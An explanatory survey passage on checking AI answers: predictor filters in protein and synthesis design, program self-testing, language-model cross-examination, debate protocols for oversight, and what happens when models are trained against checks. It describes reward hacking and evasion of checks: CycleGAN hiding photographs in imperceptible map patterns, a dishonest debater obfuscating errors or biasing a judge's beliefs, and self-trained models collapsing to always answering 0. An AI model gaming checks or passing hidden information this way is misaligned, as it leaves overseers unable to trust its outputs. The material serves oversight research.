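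The warning is reasonable, but optimised designs can still work. Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, confirmed in the laboratory that many of their designs bound. In Shanehsazzadeh's experiment, each of the seven main design methods, including a variant of BindCraft, had a success rate between 22% and 43%, though Claude ranked those designs mainly with predictors from outside the AlphaFold family that BindCraft optimises against. The laboratory results therefore show that optimising against a predictor can produce good designs, but not that the predictor's own score measures how good they are.

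In *Single-step Retrosynthesis via Reinforcement Learning from Forward Feedback*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same reaction predictor to train and evaluate a synthesis planner. They rewarded the planner when the predictor recovered the target from the planner's suggested materials, and also when those materials matched the recorded ones. Round-trip accuracy rose from 83.1% to 90.1%, while the share of suggestions that matched the recorded materials rose only from 57.5% to 57.9%.

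The planner may have learned to find good alternatives that the database doesn't contain, or it may have learned which suggestions the predictor wrongly accepts. Neither number distinguishes between these explanations. Lan and colleagues also asked chemists to compare suggestions for 131 molecules, and the chemists preferred the new planner's to a rival's in 67.9% of comparisons. That is encouraging, but comparing the planner with its own earlier version would have been better evidence of what the extra training did. The chemists also preferred its suggestions to the recorded materials in 71.8% of comparisons, even though the recorded reactions came from patents and the new ones were untested. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that such preferences don't establish that a reaction would work.

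### What a second predictor adds

A designed antibody shows how a second predictor can help. *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* describes antibodies designed with a program derived from the structure predictor RoseTTAFold and checked with a specially trained version of RoseTTAFold2. One design attached to the right part of the coronavirus's spike protein but in the wrong orientation. AlphaFold3, released later, correctly predicted the actual orientation, so the researchers would have rejected the design if they had been able to use it as a filter. They attribute the failure to the weakness of their checker. The close relationship between the design program and the checker may have contributed, but a single case can't separate the two explanations.

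In Shanehsazzadeh's results, the three predictors that had guided the designs ranked them after the laboratory tests with an average precision of 0.52, against 0.31 expected by chance. Seven other predictors combined reached 0.57. The search could have made the first three less useful for ranking, since nearly all the designs that reached the laboratory already scored well on them. But seven predictors may simply be better than three.

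Requiring several predictors to agree on a design rejects most of the true binders. *ProtDBench* compared the top 1% of designs as ranked by each of several predictors and found largely different true binders in each set. Accepting a design that any predictor ranks highly finds more binders, but it also accepts the false positives from every predictor.

Adding predictors doesn't help when they all miss the same thing. Garcia and colleagues combined all their confidence scores and did no better than with the best one alone. In *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors* (2026), some designs passed the recommended computer checks but contained an unusual amount of alanine, one of the smallest amino acids. The researchers think this left the binding surfaces poorly packed.

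Other kinds of evidence can fill some of these gaps. The 2025 meta-analysis got better results when it combined confidence scores with physical measures, such as how closely the two surfaces fit together. *Beyond Structure and Affinity* (2026) found sequence features that were associated with laboratory success and that structural scores had missed. A predictor that models only a protein's shape can't predict whether the protein will dissolve, even if the designer runs it many times.

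## Cross-examining the answerer and its derivation

Most answers are never tested in a laboratory, and often the only source of further evidence about an answer is the system that gave it. An overseer can still ask that system more questions and check whether its replies are consistent with one another. For some mathematical tasks, researchers have proved how much this kind of questioning can establish.

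### Questioning a program

Manuel Blum, Sampath Kannan, Michael Luby, Ronitt Rubinfeld and others developed the theory in the late 1980s to catch bugs in programs. Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that comparing a program with a second one for the same task is risky, because both programmers may have made the same mistake. Blum and his colleagues instead compared the program's answers with one another.

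Suppose a program P should multiply by 3. To keep the range of numbers finite, let it work with whole numbers from 0 to 999,999 that start again from 0, like the digits on a car's mileage counter. The right function, f(x) = 3x, satisfies

f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r)

for every x and r. An overseer who can add but not multiply can pick x and r at random, ask for P(x), P(r) and P(x + r), and check whether the first two add up to the third.

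The same relation can repair a program that is usually right. Suppose P errs on 1% of inputs and the overseer wants to know f(5). If 5 is one of the bad inputs, asking for P(5) again just gives the same wrong answer. The overseer can instead pick a random r and calculate

P(5 + r) − P(r)

Since r is random, so is 5 + r, and each of the two queries has a 1% chance of being an input that P gets wrong. The result is therefore wrong at most 2% of the time, even if P always gets 5 wrong. Rubinfeld and Chronis (2006), in *Lecture 2*, repeat the calculation with new values of r and take the most common result. With three repetitions, the chance that most of the results are wrong is at most about 0.12%.

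This works only because P can't adjust its reply to one query to fit another, as a language model can in the middle of a conversation.

The repair also assumes that P is mostly right, and the random tests help to check this. A function is linear if it satisfies the relation above for every x and r. A theorem stated by Rubinfeld and Chronis implies that a program failing fewer than 1% of the random tests agrees with some linear function on at least 98% of inputs. Passing a simple majority of the tests would not guarantee agreement with a linear function on most inputs. For example, a function given by Don Coppersmith returns 1, 0 or −1 when its input leaves a remainder of 1, 0 or 2, respectively, when divided by 3. It passes seven-ninths of the tests, but the closest linear function, which always returns zero, agrees with it on only a third of inputs.

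The tests can show that P computes some linear function, but not that it computes 3x. Over the integers, the linear functions are exactly those that multiply by a constant, as Devadas and Rubinfeld (2014) note in *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers*. A program that computes 6x instead of 3x passes every test, because 6(x + r) = 6x + 6r. The likelihood ratio for this mistake is 1, and the repair method only recovers 6x more reliably.

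A single anchor settles it. The overseer knows that f(1) = 3, and the faulty program returns 6. But a program could return 3 for the input 1 and 6x for everything else, and random tests would almost never land on the input 1. It is safer to hide the anchor among random queries by checking that

P(r + 1) − P(r) = 3

for many random values of r. The faulty program then gives 6 nearly every time. Warmbrand describes a check of this kind, the neighbour test, as part of the original method.

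Devadas and Rubinfeld use a different anchor. In binary, multiplying a number b by 2ⁿ means writing n zeros after it, so the overseer can find b × 2ⁿ without using the program. The overseer then picks random values of x and checks that P(x) + P(2ⁿ − x) equals this number. In their analysis, 96 of these checks and about 1,200 ordinary ones have at least a 3/4 chance of catching a program that is wrong on an eighth of its inputs, however long the numbers are. They also give a version for an overseer who doesn't know b, but there the overseer in effect gets b from the program, and so would accept the program that computes 6x.

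### One language model questions another

Few facts obey an equation like this one, so someone has to think of further questions whose answers should be consistent with the original answer. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) gave this job to a language model, the examiner. In one example, another model, the examinee, claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera. The examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage was, who Zeus's wife was, and whether Hera had anything to do with marriage. The examinee replied that the god was Hymenaeus and that Hera was the goddess of marriage. After a follow-up question, the examiner rejected the original claim.

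Each examination ran for at most five turns and included six or seven questions on average. The examiner then had to call the claim correct or incorrect. In 9% to 15% of cases it gave no clear verdict, and the researchers counted these as rejections.

They report precision, the share of rejected claims that were wrong, and recall, the share of wrong claims that the examiner rejected. The table shows results for GPT-3, now long obsolete, as both answerer and examiner, with three examinations of each claim and a majority vote. The last three columns are calculated from the published figures.

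| Source of the questions | Claims that were right | Precision | Recall | Right claims accepted | Wrong claims accepted | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 79.8% | 80.7% | 77.9% | 95% | 22% | 4.3 |
| TriviaQA | 74.2% | 83.1% | 72.1% | 95% | 28% | 3.4 |
| Natural Questions | 50.1% | 79.3% | 76.8% | 80% | 23% | 3.4 |
| PopQA | 43.9% | 82.2% | 71.4% | 80% | 29% | 2.8 |

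These ratios are better than those of many round trips, but still modest. On PopQA, a pass raises the probability that a claim is right from 44% to 69%. Asking GPT-3 whether it was sure worked far less well, catching 19.8% of the wrong claims on TriviaQA.

The benefit of the follow-up questions is less clear. A single full examination caught 64.6% of the wrong claims on TriviaQA, and the version without follow-ups caught 64.8%. The rise to 72.1% may therefore have come mostly from holding three examinations and taking a vote.

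Cohen and colleagues also had the models make up false answers on purpose. ChatGPT, for instance, produced the claim that Fontenay was in "the beautiful country of Antarctica". With GPT-3 in both roles, the examiner rejected 98.5% of the invented claims on TriviaQA, compared with 72.1% of GPT-3's own mistakes. A model that knows the right answer tends to contradict its invented one when questioned further, while a model that is mistaken may repeat the mistake. The 98.5% rate is weak evidence that the examiner would catch a model trying to keep up a lie, because the researchers asked only for a false claim and apparently gave the model no reason to defend it.

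The researchers read 96 examinations to see which errors survived. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered at least one question wrongly. One false claim was that an octahedron has eight corners. When asked about this, the examinee repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each corner. Both statements are true of a cube, but an octahedron has six corners, with four edges meeting at each.

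The examinee's two statements fit together well. Eight corners with three edges each make 12 edges, since every edge joins two corners, and an octahedron does have 12 edges. To find the contradiction, the examiner would have to ask how many faces there are and know Euler's formula, which holds for any solid without dents or holes:

corners − edges + faces = 2

An octahedron has eight faces, and 8 − 12 + 8 is 4. But if the model had confused the two solids completely, it would have said six faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 is 2. Every reply would be wrong about the octahedron or right only by coincidence, and the replies would all agree with one another, like those of the program that computes 6x. The name could serve as an anchor, because "octahedron" comes from the Greek for eight faces.

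Rewording a question sometimes corrects an error that repeating it does not. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, describe a model that kept wrongly answering that 3,691 is not prime, usually because it was supposedly divisible by 7 and 13. When they asked whether the only factors of 3,691 were itself and one, the model correctly answered yes. A second model also got it right. They combined rewording the question and asking a second model in a score for how suspicious an answer is. On two sets of open-ended questions, a wrong answer scored higher than a right one 88.0% and 77.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Comparing repeated answers to the original question did worse, by 13.8 and 6.7 percentage points.

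On yes-or-no questions the figures were 99.4% and 97.0%, but one of those tests was too easy. Every number it asked about was prime, so the right answer was always "yes" and every wrong answer was a made-up "no". The check would have scored perfectly even with a model that called every number prime.

Newer models may still have this problem, since the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues studied did not become rarer as models grew. The protocol by Marro and colleagues doesn't rely on contradictions alone, since critics must back each accusation with a witness, a short demonstration of the error. But a mistaken date in a trivia answer usually has no such demonstration.

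### Checking one step of a long derivation

The model that denied that 3,691 is prime also gave a reason, which was easier to check than the answer. The reason was wrong because 3,691 is not divisible by 7. Since 7 × 527 = 3,689, the division leaves a remainder of 2. A derivation gives the overseer more places to look for a mistake, but a long one may have too many steps for anyone to check.

In *debate*, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge, and one of them can point to the place that matters. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give a version with cross-examination that has three steps:

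1. Debater A writes out the whole computation that leads to its answer.
2. Debater B names one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge looks up the earlier results which that step uses and checks only that step. A wins if the step is correct, and B wins if it isn't.

This works because correct steps from the right starting point lead to the right answer, so if A's answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong. B can redo the computation and find such a step. If A's answer is right and A has written out the true computation, any step B picks will pass.

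Some steps may depend on human judgement, such as deciding whether a medical study has a clear flaw. A proof checker such as Lean can't verify those. Let T be the number of steps in the computation and l the length of the longest question that it puts to a person. For any yes-or-no question that such a computation can settle, the theorem guarantees a protocol with these costs:

- time for each debater: O(T log T)
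- time for the judge: O(l log T)
- human judgements: O(1)

O means "at most in proportion to", for large values, and O(1) means a number that does not grow with T. If a computation grows from a million steps to a billion, log T grows by only half, and so does the limit on the judge's time, while the debaters' limit grows 1,500-fold. The judge in this protocol checks only one step, so it needs at most one human judgement.

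Debate can also work without cross-examination, but the judge then has more to read. A gives the state of the computation at the halfway point, B says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. A computation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. The judge has to read each state in full, so the judge's time is O(S log T), where S is the memory the computation uses and T is the number of steps.

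Cross-examination lets the judge question separate copies of each debater that cannot communicate. Without it, a debater can keep moving a mistake to earlier steps. Suppose A claims that 20 + 30 + 40 + 50 = 150, when the right total is 140. B disputes the last addition, so the judge asks A what the total was before it. If A knows which step is in dispute, it can answer 100, because 100 + 50 is 150. If B then disputes the step before, A can say that the total had been 60, because 60 + 40 is 100. With only three additions, A soon runs out of earlier steps, but in a computation of a million steps it could keep doing this for a very long time.

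A copy that doesn't know which step is in dispute can't do this. If all the copies answer from one fixed derivation, the mistake stays in one place and B can point to it. If they answer from different derivations, their replies may contradict one another. The paper notes that with a language model, the judge can get the same effect by removing the earlier messages before asking the next question.

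Separate copies can still share errors. If B is a copy of A that has learned the same mistake, it will not object to it. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that an honest B does the computation correctly. It also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that a patient person could, in principle, have checked the whole derivation.

The paper also has a second theorem, for cases where people disagree with one another. In its example, A reviews studies on caffeine and learning, and estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If B disputes the estimate, the judge asks a sample of people, and A wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to 75%. The sample size doesn't grow with the length of the review, as long as small errors in these percentages cause only small errors in the conclusion.

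The sample size doesn't grow, but it is still enormous. Suppose that if every percentage is off by at most one point, the probability of reaching the conclusion changes by less than one point. The protocol's formulas then require about 20 million judgements on the disputed step. The researchers chose the constants to make a proof work, so a practical version could probably use far fewer.

### A wrong derivation with no findable mistake

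The first theorem works because A has to write everything out and B has time to redo it. Many arguments are too long for that, so the debaters expand only the parts in dispute. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater could exploit this, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two large secret primes, such as RSA-896. A claims that x is prime. A number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, so A divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. B has to say which of the ten claims is false. A then divides that range into ten smaller ones, and so on.

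Both debaters know that A is wrong, because a standard test quickly shows that x is not prime. But the test doesn't reveal a factor, so B can only guess where the mistake is. If B has to guess correctly six times in a row, it will succeed in about one debate in a million. A judge who relies on B to find the faulty step will nearly always side with A.

In this example the judge could also run the test and ignore the debate. The danger is in questions where the debaters have good evidence that an answer is wrong but no such test to convince a judge. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the problem also arose on its own in earlier debate experiments.

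### Asking for probabilities instead of the mistake

Their solution, *prover-estimator debate*, no longer asks B to find the mistake. One system, the prover, gives an answer and splits its argument into a few subclaims. The other, the estimator, states how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and splits it further. In the last round, a person judges the small claim that remains.

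In each round after the opening estimate, the prover earns

weight × s × (outcome − p)

Here p is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim under discussion. The number s is 1 if the prover called p too low, −1 if it called p too high and 0 if it accepted p. The outcome is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if false. In the last round, a person decides whether the claim is true. In earlier rounds, the protocol draws answers to the subclaims at random from the estimator's new probabilities and works out what they imply about the claim. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and later rounds have larger weights.

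Suppose the prover claims, falsely, that x is prime. The estimator can assign equal probability to each of the ten ranges being the only one that contains a factor. Each subclaim, that a given range contains no factor, then has a 90% chance of being true, although they can't all be true. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and bets that 90% is too low, and a person could settle it at once, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, before weighting. Its average gain is zero, so obfuscation doesn't help it, even though the estimator never finds the factor.

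The problem arises when the prover is right that x is prime, but the estimator's probabilities still imply that one of the ten ranges contains a factor, with a 10% chance for each. Each estimate is then wrong by only 0.1. In the next round, the estimator can spread that 10% over ten smaller ranges, so that each estimate is wrong by 0.01. After six rounds, each estimate is wrong by only one in a million, and an honest prover earns almost nothing for pointing out the error.

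Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the probability of misjudging each subclaim is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion is wrong is at most ρε. For the ten ranges, ρ is 10 because a mistake about any one of them changes the conclusion.

Their example of a more stable argument is one that rests on a majority of scientific studies. Suppose eight of 12 studies find that a drug works. To deny that most of the 12 do, the estimator has to doubt at least two of the eight. If it spreads the doubt evenly, each of the eight estimates is wrong by 0.25, so ρ is 4. An error shrinks at most fourfold per round, rather than twelvefold, as it would if the conclusion depended on every study.

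The main theorem gives two guarantees for a debate with d levels of subclaims:

- A prover that knows the answers to all its subclaims and uses a ρ-stable argument can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, against any estimator.
- Against a good enough estimator, no prover can average more than c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where c is the share of questions it answers correctly and η is a small number chosen in advance.

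A prover that answers only 60% of questions correctly can therefore earn at most about 60% of the reward guaranteed to an honest one. The second guarantee doesn't require stability. If an argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a right answer, but it still doesn't reward wrong ones. A mathematical proof in which every step is essential is unstable, and the researchers suggest checking such claims in Lean instead.

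The gain over guessing is largest when an argument has many subclaims and ρ is small. With 12 subclaims, ρ = 4 and six levels, a useful signal appears about once in 4,000 debates (4⁶), compared with once in 3 million if B has to guess. But the limit on the estimator's size grows quickly with the number of subclaims, q. It contains the factor 2 to the power of 3q, which is about 69 billion for 12 subclaims. This is only an upper limit from the proof, so a trained model might be much smaller. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that already has access to the right answers, so it establishes that a good estimator exists, but not how to train one or whether training would find one.

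The guarantees also concern averages over many questions. They show that right answers are rewarded more, which is useful for training, but they don't give a false acceptance rate for a single answer. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities. Three of the researchers found and corrected the mistake.

According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, most experiments on debate have used language models as both debaters and judges, and there are some signs that debate makes judgements more accurate. They leave the question of how well the prover-estimator rules work in practice to future work.

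### What else the judge learns

A debate can reach the right verdict and still influence what the judge believes about other questions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who argues this wins with true statements. But it also chooses its evidence to persuade the judge that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge has checked the claim about safety but not the reasoning about maintenance.

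Their theorems concern the version of the 2023 protocol in which A states a probability at each step. A adds a small amount Δ to every probability if some hidden fact is true and subtracts it if the fact is false. If Δ is small enough, B has no grounds to object and A's chance of winning barely changes. The information the shifts reveal about the hidden fact still grows at least in proportion to Δ²T over T steps, until little is left to reveal. With the constants from the caffeine example, A could safely shift each probability by up to about 0.04 percentage points, and the judge could then learn much about the hidden fact over several million steps.

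Holland and colleagues propose letting B object to a persistent bias as well as to a single bad estimate. Averaging over 10,000 steps makes the check 100 times as sensitive to bias, because only the random errors average out, but the judge has to do more work.

This objection doesn't affect the guarantee about the verdict. The theorems also measure how much the judge could learn about the hidden fact, not whether anyone would come to believe something false. Still, an overseer who asked whether the bridge was safe, and also formed a view about who was to blame, would have checked only whether the bridge was safe.

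## What happens when a model is trained to pass the check

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate for training, and their theorem limits the reward any prover can get. Most backward checks have no such theorem. Researchers usually measure a check's error rates on answers from a model that was not trained to pass it, and training can change those rates.

Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are right, and a check passes 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 90% of the answers that pass are right. If the overseer uses the check only to select among finished answers, these rates stay the same, because selection doesn't change the model.

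Training does alter it. Developers often reward answers that pass while penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give the formula for the best response to such a reward:

new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(r/β) / Z

Here r is the reward for answer y (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If exp(1/β) is 100, passing answers become 100 times as likely relative to failing ones. In the example, the model is then right 89% of the time instead of 50%. But 92% of its wrong answers now pass, as do nearly all its right ones, so the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 9 to 1.1 and the check barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

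Training can also make a model favor wrong answers that would almost never come up in selection. Suppose a model gives the right answer 999 times in 1,000, and the check passes that answer 90% of the time. The remaining time, the model gives a wrong answer that always passes. An overseer who picks from eight answers will see the wrong one less than 1% of the time. But if r is each answer's average reward and β is 0.01, the formula makes the wrong answer 22 times as likely as the right one after training.

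These calculations assume that the check stays fixed. If the backward model is also being trained, it can adapt to the forward model's mistakes.

### Photographs hidden in maps

CycleGAN is a system that learns to translate between two kinds of image without matched pairs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns photographs into maps, and another, G, turns maps into photographs. Two further networks learn to tell generated images from real ones, which pushes F and G to produce realistic output. Training also minimises the round-trip error

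‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

where x is a photograph and y is a map. The hope was that F would have to express the photograph's content in the map, with roads as roads and parks as parks.

The round trip worked suspiciously well. One photograph that the networks had not seen in training showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, but the dots reappeared in the reconstructed photograph. They could not have come from an ordinary map, because the same map would fit many photographs with different roofs and trees.

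To find the missing details, Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast of the map, and areas that had looked blank turned out to contain a fine pattern. They then added random noise z to the maps of 50 photographs and measured how much the reconstructions changed:

V = average of ‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖

V came close to its maximum once the noise reached about three brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which changed neighbouring pixels together, had little effect. So most of the information about the photograph was in differences between neighbouring pixels that were too small for people to see.

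The researchers also edited a tree into a grass field at two places and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees. Adding one of the changes to a different map did not reliably produce a tree.

In a last experiment, the researchers kept G fixed and searched for a map that it would turn into a photograph they had chosen. Starting from virtually any map, they could find one that looked identical to it but produced the chosen photograph. The change they needed became smaller as CycleGAN's training progressed, so G was becoming more sensitive to the hidden channel while F was learning to use it. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction and the hidden pattern provided it, so neither network needed any intention to hide information.

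### Attempts to close the channel

An obvious remedy is to add noise to the map during training, but noise narrows a hidden channel without closing it. An image of 256 × 256 pixels, with three colour values each, contains 196,608 values. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, a signal one-third as strong as the noise can still carry

½ log₂(1 + 1/9) ≈ 0.076 bits

per value, or about 15,000 bits per image.

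Altering the images in other ways has also failed. Gao, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing*, studied StarGAN, a program that uses a round trip to learn to edit portraits. When it added glasses to a face, the wrinkles and moles disappeared, but they came back when it removed the glasses. The researchers blurred, flipped and rotated the edited images during training, and the program still passed the round-trip check without drawing the details.

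They removed the need for a hidden channel by feeding the original's fine detail directly into the later stages of the generator. They also added a network that judged whether the fine detail in the output looked real. This suits portraits, where wrinkles should survive the edit, but not maps, which shouldn't show the dots on a roof. For maps, Chu and colleagues proposed adding a separate image channel to hold whatever the visible map leaves out.

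In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) used CycleGAN to turn drawings of cell nuclei, called masks, into artificial microscope images for training a program that finds nuclei. In one severe case, the image showed a single nucleus, yet the backward network recovered almost the entire mask. The researchers then filtered out the finest half of each image's frequencies before passing it to the backward network. The program trained on the resulting images scored 5.4 percentage points higher on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed and false detections.

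The filter only partly solved the original problem, because the images still differed from the masks they were supposed to depict. But the images matched the masks that the backward network recovered from them, so the researchers used the recovered masks as labels instead. The backward network now relied on what was visible, but the forward network still left out parts of the mask.

### Rewarding a language model for recovering its input

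She, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *DuPO*, turn the trick of hiding a number into a training reward. If the hidden part of the input is B and the model returns B′, the reward is proportional to

exp(−λ × d(B, B′))

where d measures the difference and λ sets how heavily the reward penalises it. For mathematics, d depends only on whether the two numbers match. For translation, it uses BLEU. The same model performs both steps.

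The training by She and colleagues improved results on tests outside the round trip. Across 756 translation directions, a 7-billion-parameter translator's score on COMET, an automatic measure of quality, rose from 87.0 to 89.1. On a harder set, human raters gave the trained model 3.67 out of 4, about the same as GPT-4o's 3.66, but they did not rate the model as it was before training. In mathematics, accuracy on four sets of competition problems rose by an average of 6.4 points. Using the check only to rank finished answers, without any training, raised accuracy by 9.3 points. The two gains in mathematics may not come from the same models, but the second shows that a developer can benefit from a round trip without training on it.

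Like other round trips, this one can't detect shared errors. When it is scored with BLEU, it also favours copied text and idioms translated word for word. A developer could guard against copying by withholding the reward whenever a language identification program detects the wrong language, but that would not help with the idioms.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Models can also be trained with a reward that needs no backward step. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. At its peak, this training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on three competition tests. On two of the three training sets, peak accuracy matched that of training with the correct answers.

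The third set, DAPO, contained about 17,400 problems. Accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps, reached 75% of the final level achieved by training with correct answers, and then fell sharply. As accuracy fell, the reward suddenly jumped. The model had begun to end its responses with almost the same answer whatever the question. Training for more than two passes through another set, MATH, caused a similar collapse.

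*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller model after 846 training steps. Asked how much sucrose to dissolve in some water, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel. Every attempt at each problem ended in 0, so both answers earned the full reward.

On a single question, the reward strengthens whichever answer is already most common. Suppose that answer is wrong and has a 40% share, while the right answer has 35%. If each round of training doubles the odds of the leading answer, its share rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the share converges to 100%, whether or not the answer is right.

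He et al. compared five rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence. Accuracy eventually fell in nearly all settings, and even the most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps. A reward that multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens led to very short answers, since every extra token lowers the product. Others that averaged the model's uncertainty over the response led to repetition.

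Changing the voting method can help. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a method that also uses the answers to a reworded version of each question. In its experiments, this vote's accuracy stayed stable while the ordinary vote's fell sharply. Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, instead sample answers twice, the second time after temporarily lowering the probability of the model's most likely responses. They choose the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its shares in the two samples, so an answer with 30% both times (a score of 0.30) beats one with 60% and 10% (0.17).

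The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks after two passes through about 14,000 problems.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary vote | Vote with reworded questions | Dual consensus | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.3% | 27.8% | 30.6% | 31.4% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.0% | 46.4% | 46.7% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.9% | 50.2% | 50.2% | 50.9% | 53.5% |

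The alternatives help most with the Llama model, where the ordinary vote gives almost no improvement. For the largest model, training with any of the three votes works much less well than training with the correct answers.

He and colleagues expect more from rewards that don't come from the model's own confidence, and they include DuPO's among these. The distinction is useful because DuPO's target is part of the input, which training can't change, while a majority vote's target changes as the model does. But in DuPO the model also performs the backward step, so training can still change how it reconstructs that part of the input from its own answers.

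### Why wrong votes can still improve a model

Some results from He and colleagues are hard to explain by looking at each question separately. They trained a model on 32 problems chosen so that its most common answer was nearly always wrong. The model kept getting those problems wrong but improved on two other sets.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Training adds up the adjustments from a batch of questions and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. If 256 wrong votes each contribute an error of size 1, the total error is 256 when the errors all point the same way, but only about 16, the square root of 256, when their directions are unrelated. The useful parts of the adjustments tend to point the same way, so in a large batch they can outweigh many unrelated errors.

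To test this, the researchers calculated the update that each reward would produce from the same set of responses. The table compares the direction of each update with the direction of an update based on correct answers, after correcting for sampling noise. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative cosine means they point partly in opposite directions.

| Reward, for Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Responses with the wrong reward | Cosine |
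|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct rewards, some reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct rewards, some reversed according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct rewards, some reversed according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

The cosine for the random errors is slightly above 1 because it is an estimate. If a fraction ε of the rewards are reversed at random, the expected update is 1 − 2ε times the correct one. Reversing 20% therefore makes the update 40% smaller but leaves its direction unchanged. Errors that follow a rule are far more harmful, even at the same rate. On all five models tested, the cosine for the majority vote was 1 within the margin of error.

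This result applies to each update separately. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps and measured the accuracy of its majority answers on 500 problems. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% when they trained it with votes, and to 84.5% when they trained it with correct answers. They also found that the errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

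The findings about collapse and cancellation are compatible if errors start out unrelated and later become shared. A model that answers 0 to everything makes the same mistake on every question, so its errors don't cancel. Wilson and colleagues trained on 5,120 questions, with 256 per step. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 per step, and their model's accuracy peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 questions. Wilson and colleagues' run may have ended too early to show a collapse. Their larger batches may also have helped, since they estimate that the shared signal starts to dominate at around 40 or 50 questions.

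They expect votes to work less well if a model sees the same questions repeatedly, but He and colleagues found evidence of the opposite. Their model went through a set of 32 problems 600 times in 600 steps without collapsing, but collapsed after little more than one pass through a set of 16,384. The model drifted much less from its original behaviour when trained on the smaller set, and they suggest that training on a few problems changes a model only locally.

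### Whether a round trip guarantees a true explanation

*Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) makes a stronger claim for training on round trips. Formal verification software checks whether a system, such as a bank's approval process, can break a given rule, and it produces a certificate recording the evidence. The researchers train one network to explain certificates in English and another to rebuild the certificate from the explanation. A program then compares the facts in the original and rebuilt certificates.

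The paper states that this "enforces soundness by construction", meaning that the explanation can't contain invented facts. If the first network mentions a step that isn't in the certificate, the second should include it in the rebuilt version, and the comparison will reveal it. This assumes that the second network gives English words their usual meanings. Suppose the first network swaps the terms "sanctions screening" and "collateral check" throughout the explanation. If the second network learns to swap them back, the rebuilt certificate will match the original even though the explanation is false.

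Other parts of the system make this unlikely. The first network also trains on reference explanations, which use the correct names, and it can copy names directly from the certificate. The words get their ordinary meaning from these two features rather than from the round trip.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested for a private code. Given the first network's unaltered explanations, the second network rebuilt 61.7% of certificates without a wrong fact. The share fell to 6.2% when the researchers shuffled the words, 17.1% when they exchanged two names, and zero when they replaced all the content with random words. They conclude that these results rule out a private code. The results do show that the second network depends on the words, but a network that had learned the switched names would depend on them too, so the test would give much the same result either way.

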